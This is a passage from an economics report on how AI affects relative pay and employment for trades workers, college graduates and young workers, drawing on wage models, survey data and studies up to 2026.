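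These results don't bear directly on Karp's claim because all workers in the model earn the same wage. They are identical and move freely between jobs, so a programmer who loses a job can immediately become a plumber. The model can show whether workers as a whole gain from cheaper cognitive work, but not whether plumbers gain on programmers. It also assumes that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work, though robots might change that. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) similarly finds that physical work protects labour, because if some physical tasks stay too expensive to automate, workers' share of national income settles above zero even when AI can do all the cognitive work.

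### Why trades workers would need barriers to gain more than others

Trades workers' pay can pull ahead only if something stops cognitive workers from moving into the trades. The simplest way to model this is to rule out switching. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) does so by dividing people into a cognitive type and a manual type. It assumes that AI complements manual labour more than cognitive labour, so that the ratio of cognitive to manual wages falls as AI grows. Because the model assumes this fall, it is not evidence that it will happen in practice.

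Carpena and Galle allow for everything between no movement and free movement. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, derive how much an occupation's relative wage changes when technology lowers the cost of what it produces. The change in the wage is the change in cost multiplied by

(σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1)

σ measures how easily machines replace workers within the occupation, ψ measures how strongly demand for its output responds to a lower price, and κ measures how easily workers change occupations. Workers in the exposed occupation gain if ψ is larger than σ, because customers buy so much more of the cheaper output, and lose if σ is larger.

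The easier it is for workers to leave an exposed job, the less its pay falls relative to other jobs. For an occupation with a σ of 2.5, close to Carpena and Galle's value for scientific technicians, and their ψ of 1.34, the relative wage falls by 4.8% if AI lowers the cost of the occupation's output by 10% and nobody can leave (κ = 1). It falls by 2.7% with a κ of 2.9, their estimate for workers over 46, and by 1.9% with a κ of 4.8, their estimate for workers under 33. With perfect mobility, it doesn't fall at all.

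Carpena and Galle then estimate the effects of AI about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. They start from an experiment in which GPT-4 helped management consultants finish tasks 25.1% faster, and scale that gain by each occupation's exposure to AI. Real wages rise in all nine of their occupation groups. The group that includes mechanics and transport workers gains the most, 4.8%, while administrative workers gain 3.6% and scientific technicians 3.5%. Mechanics and transport workers thus gain a tiny premium of about 1.3% over technicians. Employment shifts more than relative pay. Technicians' share of jobs falls by 2.5%, and that of mechanics and transport workers rises by almost 1.5%. AI has become much more capable since GPT-4, so the gaps could now be wider. The estimate supports the direction of Karp's claim about relative pay, but office workers' real wages also rise.

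How fast pay gaps close depends on κ, and there is evidence that office workers move into manual work less easily than into other office jobs. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) maps 306 US occupations by cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill and estimates how readily workers substitute between them depending on how far apart they are. The elasticity is 4.8 between two cognitive occupations but only 1.10 across different kinds of skill. If one occupation's pay rises by 10% relative to another's, its employment relative to the other rises by nearly 60% in the first case and about 11% in the second. The elasticity between two manual occupations is also fairly low, at 2.1, so roofers wouldn't quickly move into electrical work either.

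Fan also notes that AI affects similar occupations at the same time. A data analyst could most easily become a market researcher or a financial analyst, but AI threatens those jobs too, so workers recover only a small part of their losses by switching. This helps trades workers, since the people most likely to want their jobs are the least suited to them. The evidence is indirect, though, because Fan estimated the elasticities from how pay and employment responded to automation between 1980 and 2010, which mostly affected routine manual work. Few office workers had reason to retrain as plumbers in those years, so their response to a large and lasting loss of office jobs could be stronger.

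Some physical jobs are also much easier to enter than others. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, the economist Raghuram Rajan and the law student Akhil Rajan expect unemployed office workers to apply first for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, which would lower pay in those jobs. Machinists, plumbers and masons would be safe for longer, until office workers had time to retrain or robots became good enough to do the work. In that case trades workers would gain relative to both graduates and other workers without degrees.

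The speed of AI matters because retraining takes years. When Fan simulated AI reaching the scale of past automation by 2030, movement between jobs at first absorbed less than a third of the change in demand for workers, compared with two-thirds over the decades of earlier automation. Any pay premium for trades workers would therefore probably be largest early on and shrink as newcomers qualified.

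### The trades' customers

All these models assume that people buy whatever the economy produces. But even scarce plumbers may have less work if their customers lose their jobs. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm Citrini Research, made this fear famous. It is a fictional memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, the laid-off workers spend less, and companies with falling sales cut costs by buying more AI.

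Trades workers lose out in two ways in this scenario. Displaced professionals take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages there, and they cut their spending. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 to driving for Uber for $45,000. Citrini Research estimates that white-collar workers make up half of US employment and about 75% of discretionary consumer spending, and that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, including home renovations. It estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would reduce discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. Job openings in construction, health care and the trades hold up fairly well, but real wages fall for both office and manual workers. Alap Shah, who co-wrote the scenario, argued on a podcast quoted by Landymore in *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It'll Cause Huge Problems* that if 5% of people lost their jobs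 and found no white-collar work, they would have to join the gig economy or the blue-collar workforce.

The scenario drew many objections. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told a reporter that it "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to Claims Journal (2026). Whatever an economy produces and sells is income to someone, so AI that raises production also raises income and spending. In the worked example, when AI produces the second unit of cognitive output by itself, cognitive workers' income falls by 0.28, but physical workers' income rises by 0.39 and the owners of AI receive 0.22. Even if the owners spent nothing, total spending would still be 1.11, compared with 1 before AI. But the example assumes that everyone has a job, which Citrini Research doubts. The accounting rule also holds in recessions, when people spend less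 and total income falls to match.

The effect on trades workers' pay depends partly on what happens to the money that firms save. In the scenario, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI ends up spending $70 million and $20 million, which saves it $15 million. If competition forces the company to pass this on through lower prices, its customers have $15 million more to spend on other things, including plumbing. If the company keeps the money as profit, the effect depends on whether its shareholders spend or invest it. The Rajans argue that if AI companies compete with one another, AI stays cheap, prices fall and expanding firms hire elsewhere, whereas a few dominant AI companies could keep most of the gains. They consider competition more likely on current trends.

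The speed of the collapse is another weak point. The economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, said the scenario assumes that large organisations respond "way, way more quickly than is plausible". A slower decline in office work would leave more time for other spending to grow.

In a note quoted by Landymore, Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore, accepted that some manual workers would lose out, either because white-collar customers spent less or because displaced office workers competed with them. But he argued that others have distinct physical skills that complement AI. As AI-led tasks became cheaper, people would buy more of the products that combine them with physical work. Manual workers' own productivity would rise much more slowly, so meeting that demand would require more of them. He concluded that they "would see large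 relative wage gains" and "certainly would consume."

Guha's argument about pay matches the worked example with little crowding, and Fan's estimates suggest that skills keep many newcomers out. The argument about spending is weaker, at least for the trades. Construction and extraction workers hold about 4% of US jobs and earn roughly average pay, so doubling their wages would add about 4% to total wages. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and earn more than average, so an 8% fall in their pay would cancel that gain.

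Trades workers also differ in who pays them. A kitchen fitter whose customers are mostly accountants depends on incomes that AI threatens. An electrician who wires data centres depends on AI investment, which keeps booming in Citrini Research's scenario while consumer spending collapses. Cheaper cognitive work could therefore raise one trade's pay and lower another's, even if both were equally hard to enter.

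## Has the college wage premium fallen, and is AI the cause?

The US college wage premium has fallen since 2022, and AI probably accounts for less than half of the drop. In an abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín report that the premium fell from 0.626 log points (about 87%) in 2022 to 0.575 (about 78%) in 2026.

The figures come from the Current Population Survey's pay questions, which go to a quarter of the sample each month. According to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026), the three economists compared the hourly pay of workers aged 16 to 64 who have at least a bachelor's degree with that of workers without one. On this measure the premium was about 51% in 1979, peaked in the mid-2010s and is now back at its mid-1990s level.

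### Where the fall came from

Between 2022 and 2026, graduates' real hourly pay fell by about 2%, while pay for workers without degrees rose by about 3.3%. Roughly three-fifths of the narrowing in the pay gap therefore came from gains among workers without degrees.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín applied the standard supply-and-demand formula to a series that starts in 1914 to separate falling demand for graduates from a growing supply of them. They found that demand for graduates relative to other workers fell every year from 2022 to 2026, the only sustained fall in the series.

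If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1.62, the formula implies that the relative supply of graduates would have had to grow by about 9% in four years to lower the premium by 0.051 with no change in demand. Growth of 1% a year would have lowered the premium by about 0.025, half of the actual fall. With a higher σ, supply explains less of the fall in the premium and the measured fall in demand is larger, though the fall in demand may partly reflect non-graduates' rapid wage growth after the pandemic.

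### What "28 percent" means

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín used two steps to estimate AI's part. They first compared wage growth across occupations, using an index of AI exposure from zero to one. After 2022, pay grew more slowly in occupations with high scores. By 2026, a score of one rather than zero meant a wage about 0.086 log points lower than it would otherwise have been. Few people are at either extreme, and the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure meant pay about 4.9% lower.

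The paper then applies this estimate to graduates and non-graduates. In 2022 the average graduate's occupation scored 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302, because software development, writing and analysis score high while construction, moving and janitorial work score close to zero. Multiplying the gap of 0.171 by 0.086 gives 0.0147, a little over 28% of the total fall of 0.051. The College Investor reports the paper's range as 28 to 32%.

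If this estimate is right, the premium would have fallen to about 0.590 without AI, and graduates would now earn 80% more than other workers instead of 78%. AI would account for two to three of the nine percentage points that graduates lost.

The abstract calls the patterns "noncausal". Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted it on Marginal Revolution, wrote that he did not see AI "as driving these changes", though he gave no reasons. His view only partly conflicts with the estimate, which attributes less than a third of the fall to AI. That share may be too high, because exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. It could also be too low, because the calculation counts only graduates' tendency to work in exposed occupations, and a degree may also have lost value within those occupations.

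### Pay in exposed occupations

*Practice Makes Perfect* tests for that loss of value by comparing the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed, using Current Population Survey data from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, an extra year of schooling raised pay by about 7.5% in the most exposed occupations. Afterward, this return fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in the least exposed ones, which adds up to about 2% of pay over a four-year degree. The paper attributes the fall to AI cheaply supplying codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach.

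The result held up in several tests. Returns to schooling in the two groups moved together before ChatGPT, and there was no effect when the shock was dated to the start of the pandemic instead. Leaving out the technology sector made little difference. Correcting for the Census Bureau's 2023 change in how it records top earnings reduced the estimated fall from 0.55 to 0.53 points.

In exposed occupations, each additional year of experience also became worth more early in a career and less after about 18 years. The estimates imply that the wages of a worker with 18 years of experience have risen nearly 3% relative to those of a new entrant with the same schooling. AI can therefore lower the return to a degree and leave the newest graduates worst off, because they have a degree but no experience.

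Pay for new jobs suggests the same. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) covers six knowledge-intensive sectors, including finance, information and professional services, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual wage survey and data from Revelio, which compiles online résumés and job postings. By 2025, exposure to generative AI had lowered median hourly pay by 4.9% in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th. By June 2026, it had lowered advertised wages by 8.7% and starting wages by 10.8% on the same comparison. Starting pay probably moves first because employers rarely cut current employees' wages.

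The decline was 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no clear effect in senior positions. It also affected junior workers over 40, so it does not depend only on age. These declines are all smaller than the 10.8% for all new positions together, which suggests that part of the overall fall reflects a change in the mix of jobs or in the sample. Revelio also partly estimates its starting wages from the job title, location and other characteristics, so advertised wages are firmer evidence, though not every employer publishes them.

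Azar and colleagues found no detectable loss of employment, but the rate at which workers exposed to AI went straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. These workers also became less likely to leave when pay was low, which gives employers more power to hold wages down. If AI weakens people's outside options, pay could suffer even without layoffs.

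By contrast, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. It used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of over 26 million Americans. Pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for workers who stayed with one employer, but starting pay for young recruits showed no obvious relationship with exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the highly paid jobs that AI can affect most. A Dallas Fed article also reports that wages in AI-exposed sectors are not falling. But a sector's average pay can hold up because firms hire fewer juniors, and its wages can grow more slowly than those elsewhere without falling.

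The evidence on pay is mixed, but a modest fall in graduates' relative pay looks more likely than none, since it appears in household surveys, employer surveys and job advertisements. It is much less clear that the fall is anywhere near 10%.

Evidence from China fits the idea that AI helps less educated workers most. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* finds that exposure to generative AI raises pay for people with little education, and that the gain shrinks as education rises. The effect on pay is positive where few people compete for the work and strongly negative in the most crowded parts of the market. Beijing's labour market differs from the American one, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in the United States.

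### Young workers and first jobs

The clearest change in employment is among people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the data at any time, and sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

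Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%, not by a fifth, because less exposed occupations took on more of them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed occupation groups grew by about 10%. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs comes from reduced hiring, because they did not leave or lose their positions more often than others.

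Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on Claude conversations to test whether the kind of AI use matters, separating conversations in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Employment of the youngest workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this kind of use had about 10% weaker employment growth, and the effect was smaller for older workers. In occupations where people mostly work with the model, young workers' employment held steady or grew. This pattern is hard to explain by a general slowdown in office hiring.

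Exposed occupations employ many graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. If AI competes with what people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But if graduates' prospects worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller gap is closer to the truth. Occupations with few graduates show a similar gap, which suggests that education is not the whole explanation.

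ADP's customers may also not represent the whole country, because they include too many large firms and too many exposed jobs. In ADP's data, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, the gap was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The national effect could therefore be far smaller than 19%.

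Graduates' own records avoid some of these problems. In *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Orr, Tucker and Warren linked degree records to employment and earnings records. They scored each major by what AI could do in the jobs its graduates used to enter, then compared successive graduating classes. In the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors.

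This design captures a loss that a study of occupations can miss. An occupational survey counts a computer science graduate working in a café as a café worker, whose job has little exposure to AI. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, reports that employment shifted from information and professional services towards retail, hotels and restaurants. The gap narrowed as graduates changed jobs, but those from the most exposed majors had not fully caught up by the end of the study. Hill also notes that this group's earnings were already weakening before ChatGPT. AI alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 13%.

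The New York Fed series described in University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* shows that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 has been above the rate for all workers since 2022, which used to be uncommon. *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (Gaines, 2026) reports that it was still higher in August 2026. These figures are less alarming than they look, because comparing recent graduates with all workers mixes the effect of a degree with the effect of being young. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees.

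Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, made the fairer comparison. For graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, they compared unemployment in June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because new graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They found no significant rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young non-graduates. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two points to the rate, but it still showed no significant increase in 2026.

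This is good evidence against a sudden jump in joblessness in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slower deterioration, because most of the comparison years also came after ChatGPT's release. It is also consistent with the Census Bureau paper, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. The main loss so far may be in the quality of first jobs, with fewer graduates starting in the fields they trained for.

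### Other explanations

Demand for graduates had been weakening for years before AI could have affected it. According to McKay's summary, Bengali and colleagues attribute the long plateau in the premium mainly to slower growth in demand. Because the number of graduates keeps growing, slower demand growth can lower the premium without any new shock. Hassan and colleagues' theory that technologies need less skill as they age predicts a decline from the 2010s, which is consistent with when Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found that the premium peaked.

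Neither theory does much to explain why the fall became so steep after 2022, or why pay growth slowed most in the occupations that language models can help with. Ageing technology could explain that slowdown if office software from the 1990s had been making the same jobs easier, but then pay in those jobs should have been slipping before ChatGPT. *Practice Makes Perfect* found no such trend in the return to schooling.

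Remote work is a stronger rival explanation for young workers' troubles. Firms may hesitate to hire beginners they cannot train in person, and the jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) reports economist Joshua Mask's finding that people who entered remote-work occupations after 2020 earn about 2% less. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and the availability of remote work.

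When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how many job advertisements in an occupation offer remote work, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI fell only from 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler, who developed that measure of remote work, found that adjusting for it removed much more of AI's apparent effect in data from online professional profiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Azar and colleagues also adjusted for remote work, and their wage results held.

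Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and the higher cost of borrowing could have led firms to cut hiring. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity left the gap for young workers almost unchanged (17.8 points instead of 17.9). The adjustment is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity is based on the effects of interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may not capture how higher rates affected software companies that had relied on investors. Azar and colleagues instead compared occupations within the same firm or industry in the same year, so a shock to a whole firm could not create the difference.

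The end of the pandemic hiring boom is harder to rule out. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, when office workers could keep working from home. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed group rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, returning the gap to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A simple correction should have stopped at the old level, but the decline continued for more than three years. Dropping technology firms or computer occupations from the data made little difference, so a correction in technology hiring cannot explain the decline either.

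A general shortage of job openings explains much of young people's difficulty finding work, whether or not they have a degree. St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of the deterioration between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in total job openings. Demand for AI-related jobs also accounted for a meaningful share, particularly among new graduates. EPI stresses that hiring is low across industries, including those that employ few graduates, and that the information sector employs only 2.3% of young graduates. This is evidence against AI being the main cause of graduates' weak job market, but AI could still have reduced hiring further in the occupations exposed to it. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, September 2026) concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose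 tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

### The limits of comparing exposed and unexposed jobs

Nearly all these studies compare occupations or majors that AI could affect a lot with ones it could affect little, so they show only relative changes. Suppose AI raised pay by 2% in exposed jobs and by 7% in unexposed ones, because cheaper office work made everyone else more productive. The comparison would show a loss of about 5% for exposed workers, even though their pay had risen. It would show the same loss if AI had lowered pay by 5% in exposed jobs and left other pay unchanged. This hardly matters for the college wage premium, which is itself a relative measure, but it matters a great deal for judging whether AI has made graduates poorer.

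Another weakness is that the studies treat November 2022 as the moment AI arrived, although companies adopted it gradually. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. The fall in the return to schooling in *Practice Makes Perfect* appears in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when fewer firms would have been using AI. Employees may have used chatbots before their employers did, and employers may have cut hiring in anticipation. But the fall may also have come so early because something other than AI caused part of it.

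Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe, firms choose whether to adopt it. A growing company may buy AI tools and hire more people for the same reason, and a struggling one may buy them to cut costs. Firms without AI can also lose customers to those that have it, so AI can affect the comparison group too. Giving AI to randomly chosen firms would solve the first problem but not the second.

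## Are trades workers gaining, and could the gain last?

Trades workers' pay has risen faster than professionals' pay since 2022, but the gain is far smaller than headlines about $280,000 electricians suggest. The median full-time worker in construction and extraction earned 64% as much per week as the median manager or professional in 2022, and 70% as much in the third quarter of 2026. Karp predicted a shift in this direction, but part of it may come from changes in who still works in construction rather than from raises.

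### Pay in the trades and in offices

The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* profile. The same profile puts heating and cooling technicians at $61,010. The bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* gives $62,970 for plumbers in May 2024. The employer survey behind these figures excludes overtime pay, which is common in the trades.

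A household survey that includes usual overtime gives higher numbers. The median full-time electrician earned $1,376 a week in 2025, or about $71,600 a year, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time*. Heating technicians earned $1,145 a week in the matching series. In the same survey, college graduates aged 25 and over earned $1,740 and people with only a high school diploma earned $966, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An electrician therefore earned about 79% as much as a typical graduate, and a heating technician about 66%.

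The table compares the median weekly pay of full-time workers in 2022 with their pay in July to September 2026. Both sets of figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the later ones from *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). Prices rose by about 14.6% in between, and the last column adjusts for this.

| Occupation group | 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change after inflation |
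|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | $943 | $1,172 | +8.4% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | $1,043 | $1,249 | +4.5% |
| Office and administrative support | $847 | $1,011 | +4.1% |
| Production | $862 | $1,027 | +3.9% |
| Transportation and material moving | $796 | $936 | +2.6% |
| Services | $697 | $811 | +1.5% |
| Management and professional | $1,465 | $1,671 | −0.5% |

Electricians and plumbers belong to the first group, heating technicians to the second and welders to production. All three groups gained on managers and professionals, whose real pay slipped. The comparison may slightly overstate construction's gain, because it compares a summer quarter, when building crews work long hours, with a whole year.

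Office clerks do some of the work that AI can most easily take over, yet their median pay rose almost as much as that of repair workers. The number of full-time clerks fell by about 3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If those who left were the lowest paid, the median would rise even if the rest got no raise.

The same problem affects construction, on a larger scale. The number of full-time construction and extraction workers fell from 6.76 million to 6.25 million in that year, while their median pay rose by 5.1%, or about 1.6% after inflation. If all of the half-million who left had earned less than the median, and if construction pay is spread out about as widely as electricians' pay, their departure alone would have raised the median by roughly 3 to 4%. That is an extreme case, and the bureau's revisions to its population estimates every January also affect the head counts. Still,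 the typical worker who stayed may have had no real raise in the past year.

Figures for single trades are even less reliable. In the household survey, electricians' pay rose by 1.6% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The survey asks only a quarter of its 60,000 households about earnings each month, so it probably collects pay data from fewer than a hundred electricians at a time, and the 2025 jump is likely to be partly chance.

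The employer survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, covers about 1.1 million establishments and does not show a similar gain. In May 2023 it put median annual pay at $61,590 for electricians and $57,300 for heating technicians. Over the next two years the median rose by 2.6% for electricians and 6.5% for heating technicians, while prices rose by between 5 and 6%. Electricians' median pay therefore fell by about 3% in real terms, while heating technicians' rose slightly. Here the changing make-up of the workforce holds the median down, because the number of employed electricians grew by 6% over those two years and new apprentices earn less than qualified electricians. The survey also pools three years of responses, so a recent boom shows up late in its figures.

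### Where the $280,000 electrician came from

The highest pay figure in circulation comes from one anecdote. In March 2026 Mike Rowe, the presenter of the television series *Dirty Jobs*, said he had met three electricians under 30 who were earning between $240,000 and $280,000 a year at a data centre in Plano, Texas. *AI boom is fueling demand for skilled trades* (Fore, 2026) repeated the story as an example of what happens "in some cases". By July, *Data Center Electricians Are Now Earning $280,000 Per Year* (Saleem, 2026) presented the figure as a general claim, reproducing a social media post by the betting site Polymarket, and compared it with the 7.8% unemployment rate of computer engineering graduates.

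Jones (2026), in *Data Center Electrician Pay in 2026*, traced the anecdote to a talk to an audience from the investment company BlackRock and worked out how an electrician could earn that much. Jones works for Classet, which sells hiring software to contractors, but anyone can check the arithmetic. At the busiest stage of a build, crews work six 10-hour days or seven 12-hour days a week. They earn one and a half times the normal rate for overtime and sometimes double on the seventh day. Workers who live away from home also receive a daily allowance of $130 or more, often untaxed.

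Data-centre projects in Texas pay around $35 an hour, compared with about $20 at small homebuilders, according to a Texas Tribune report that Jones cites. An electrician who worked 84 hours a week for 50 weeks at the data-centre rate would earn $196,000, and the allowance would add about $45,000. Together these just reach the bottom of Rowe's range, but the electrician would be working twice the hours of an ordinary full-time job. The three electricians must have worked close to that much or earned a far higher hourly rate than most.

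The $120,000 figure is much more solid. A qualified electrician earns about that much a year for a 40-hour week at the union rate of $59.50 an hour in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Fore (2026), in *A dire electrician shortage is a ‘life or death’ threat*, got the figure from Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), the main American electricians' union. Foremen and people who work overtime can make nearly $200,000. But the region is expensive and its wage is one of the highest in the country. An apprentice Fore interviewed in Newport News, a few hours' drive away, expected to earn about $71,000 once qualified.

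Skillit, a hiring platform, puts average pay in data-centre construction at $39.33 an hour, or $81,800 a year, about 32% more than on other building sites. The premium is plausible, since other job platforms report something similar, but only a minority of trades workers receive it. In Wyoming, where a headline advertised pay of as much as $260,000 for electricians, a local union official told Cowboy State Daily (*Data Centers Behind Huge Pay For Electricians*, 2026) that members might not make that much, although he expected the building work to push up salaries.

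### Unemployment among people without degrees

Workers can also gain through better job prospects, and the most prominent evidence on this is an analysis released in September 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market think tank. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, compared each group's unemployment rate with its own range since 2003. Workers aged 22 to 34 without a degree have rarely had lower unemployment in two decades, while graduates of the same age have had higher unemployment only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–2009 recession. More physical and in-person occupations tended to have lower unemployment relative to their own past.

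The method compares each group with its own usual performance, so a group can be doing better than usual and still have higher unemployment than others. Among people aged 25 to 54, unemployment in the year to July 2026 averaged 2.7% for college graduates, 3.6% for those with some college education and 4.7% for those with only a high school diploma, which is about 1.7 times the rate for college graduates.

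Unemployment rates also leave out people who have stopped looking, are ill or are studying. Nearly a quarter of young high school graduates are outside the labour force, compared with about one in seven young college graduates. If the unemployment rates above applied to these younger graduates, about 72 of every 100 high school graduates and about 83 of every 100 college graduates would have a job.

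Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job "boom"?*, objects that a new job for someone without a degree is as likely as ever to pay badly. Over a third of the 162,000 jobs that the US economy added in August 2026 were in restaurants and bars. This is a good objection to the word "boom", and the Burning Glass result does cover waiters and security guards as well as plumbers. Guastella also claims that non-graduates are not earning more relative to graduates. They do still earn much less, with median weekly pay of $993 for high school graduates and $1,752 for college graduates, but the claim is wrong about the trend, because non-graduates' average pay has been catching up since 2022.

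### Why trades workers are scarce

Employers blame a shortage of trades workers on several causes, and it matters which is right because some will last much longer than others. Changes in pay and employment can help identify the cause. Both tend to rise when customers want more of a trade's work, whereas pay rises and employment falls when workers leave.

In construction as a whole, pay rose faster than inflation over the past year while full-time employment fell by 7.5%, which fits a shrinking supply of workers better than an AI boom. Levanon attributes the shortage to retirements and falling immigration. Higher interest rates could also have cut employment by making homes and offices more expensive to finance, but that would have weakened pay too.

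Electricians look different because their numbers have been growing. The staffing company Randstad analysed more than 50 million job advertisements and found that since late 2022 demand had risen by 18% for electricians, 25% for welders and 67% for heating and cooling engineers. The IBEW estimates that electrical work makes up between 45 and 70% of the cost of building a data centre. One site can need 1,500 workers at its peak. Membership of the IBEW's Local 26 has doubled since 2018, to more than 14,700.

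The clearest sign that data centres are responsible is that pay has risen faster at electrical contractors that work on non-residential buildings than at those that wire homes. *대졸 초급 엔지니어보다 더 번다"⋯美서 몸값 높아진 기술직* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG showing that, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, pay rose by 6.7% at the non-residential contractors and by 2.6%, about as fast as prices, at the residential ones. In a survey cited in the same report, 58% of contractors on data-centre projects said competition for skilled workers had intensified. High mortgage rates have held back house building, and electricians who work on homes have so far gained little from the boom.

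This affects how much we can learn from the trades' recent gains about AI's long-run effect on wages. In theory, cheap cognitive work makes physical work more valuable because AI helps produce more designs and permits, which lead to more buildings to wire. Today's data-centre wages come instead from spending on building AI. A warehouse boom of the same size would have done as much for electricians, and those wages would end when construction ended. So far, there is much stronger evidence for this construction effect than for the lasting one.

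Retirement is a steadier cause. Nearly 30% of union electricians are between 50 and 70, and about 20,000 electricians are likely to retire each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 72,700 openings a year for electricians between 2025 and 2035, but expects the total number of jobs to grow by only 75,900 over the whole decade, so about nine in ten openings would come from replacing people who retire or change occupation. Levanon told the Journal, "I don't think it's a temporary thing." He also points out that the number of Americans without degrees is shrinking fast.

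Other forecasts are much higher. *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) reports a need for 300,000 new electricians over the next decade on top of replacing retirees, four times the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects. It also cites a US Department of Education estimate, quoted by the property company JLL, that 2.1 million skilled trades jobs could go unfilled by 2030. Such estimates deserve some caution because they usually leave out the wage on offer, and a contractor who cannot find electricians at $30 an hour might find them at $40. If employers expected shortages of that size, pay across the trade should be rising faster than it is.

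### How quickly newcomers can arrive

Trades workers keep a gain only if something slows other people from entering their trade, and apprenticeships slow them considerably. Electricians usually train for four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year, and most states then require them to pass a test and hold a licence. Someone who lost an office job in late 2026 and started an apprenticeship at once would qualify in 2030 or 2031. Heating technicians can start sooner, since most enter with a certificate rather than an apprenticeship, and construction labourers need neither.

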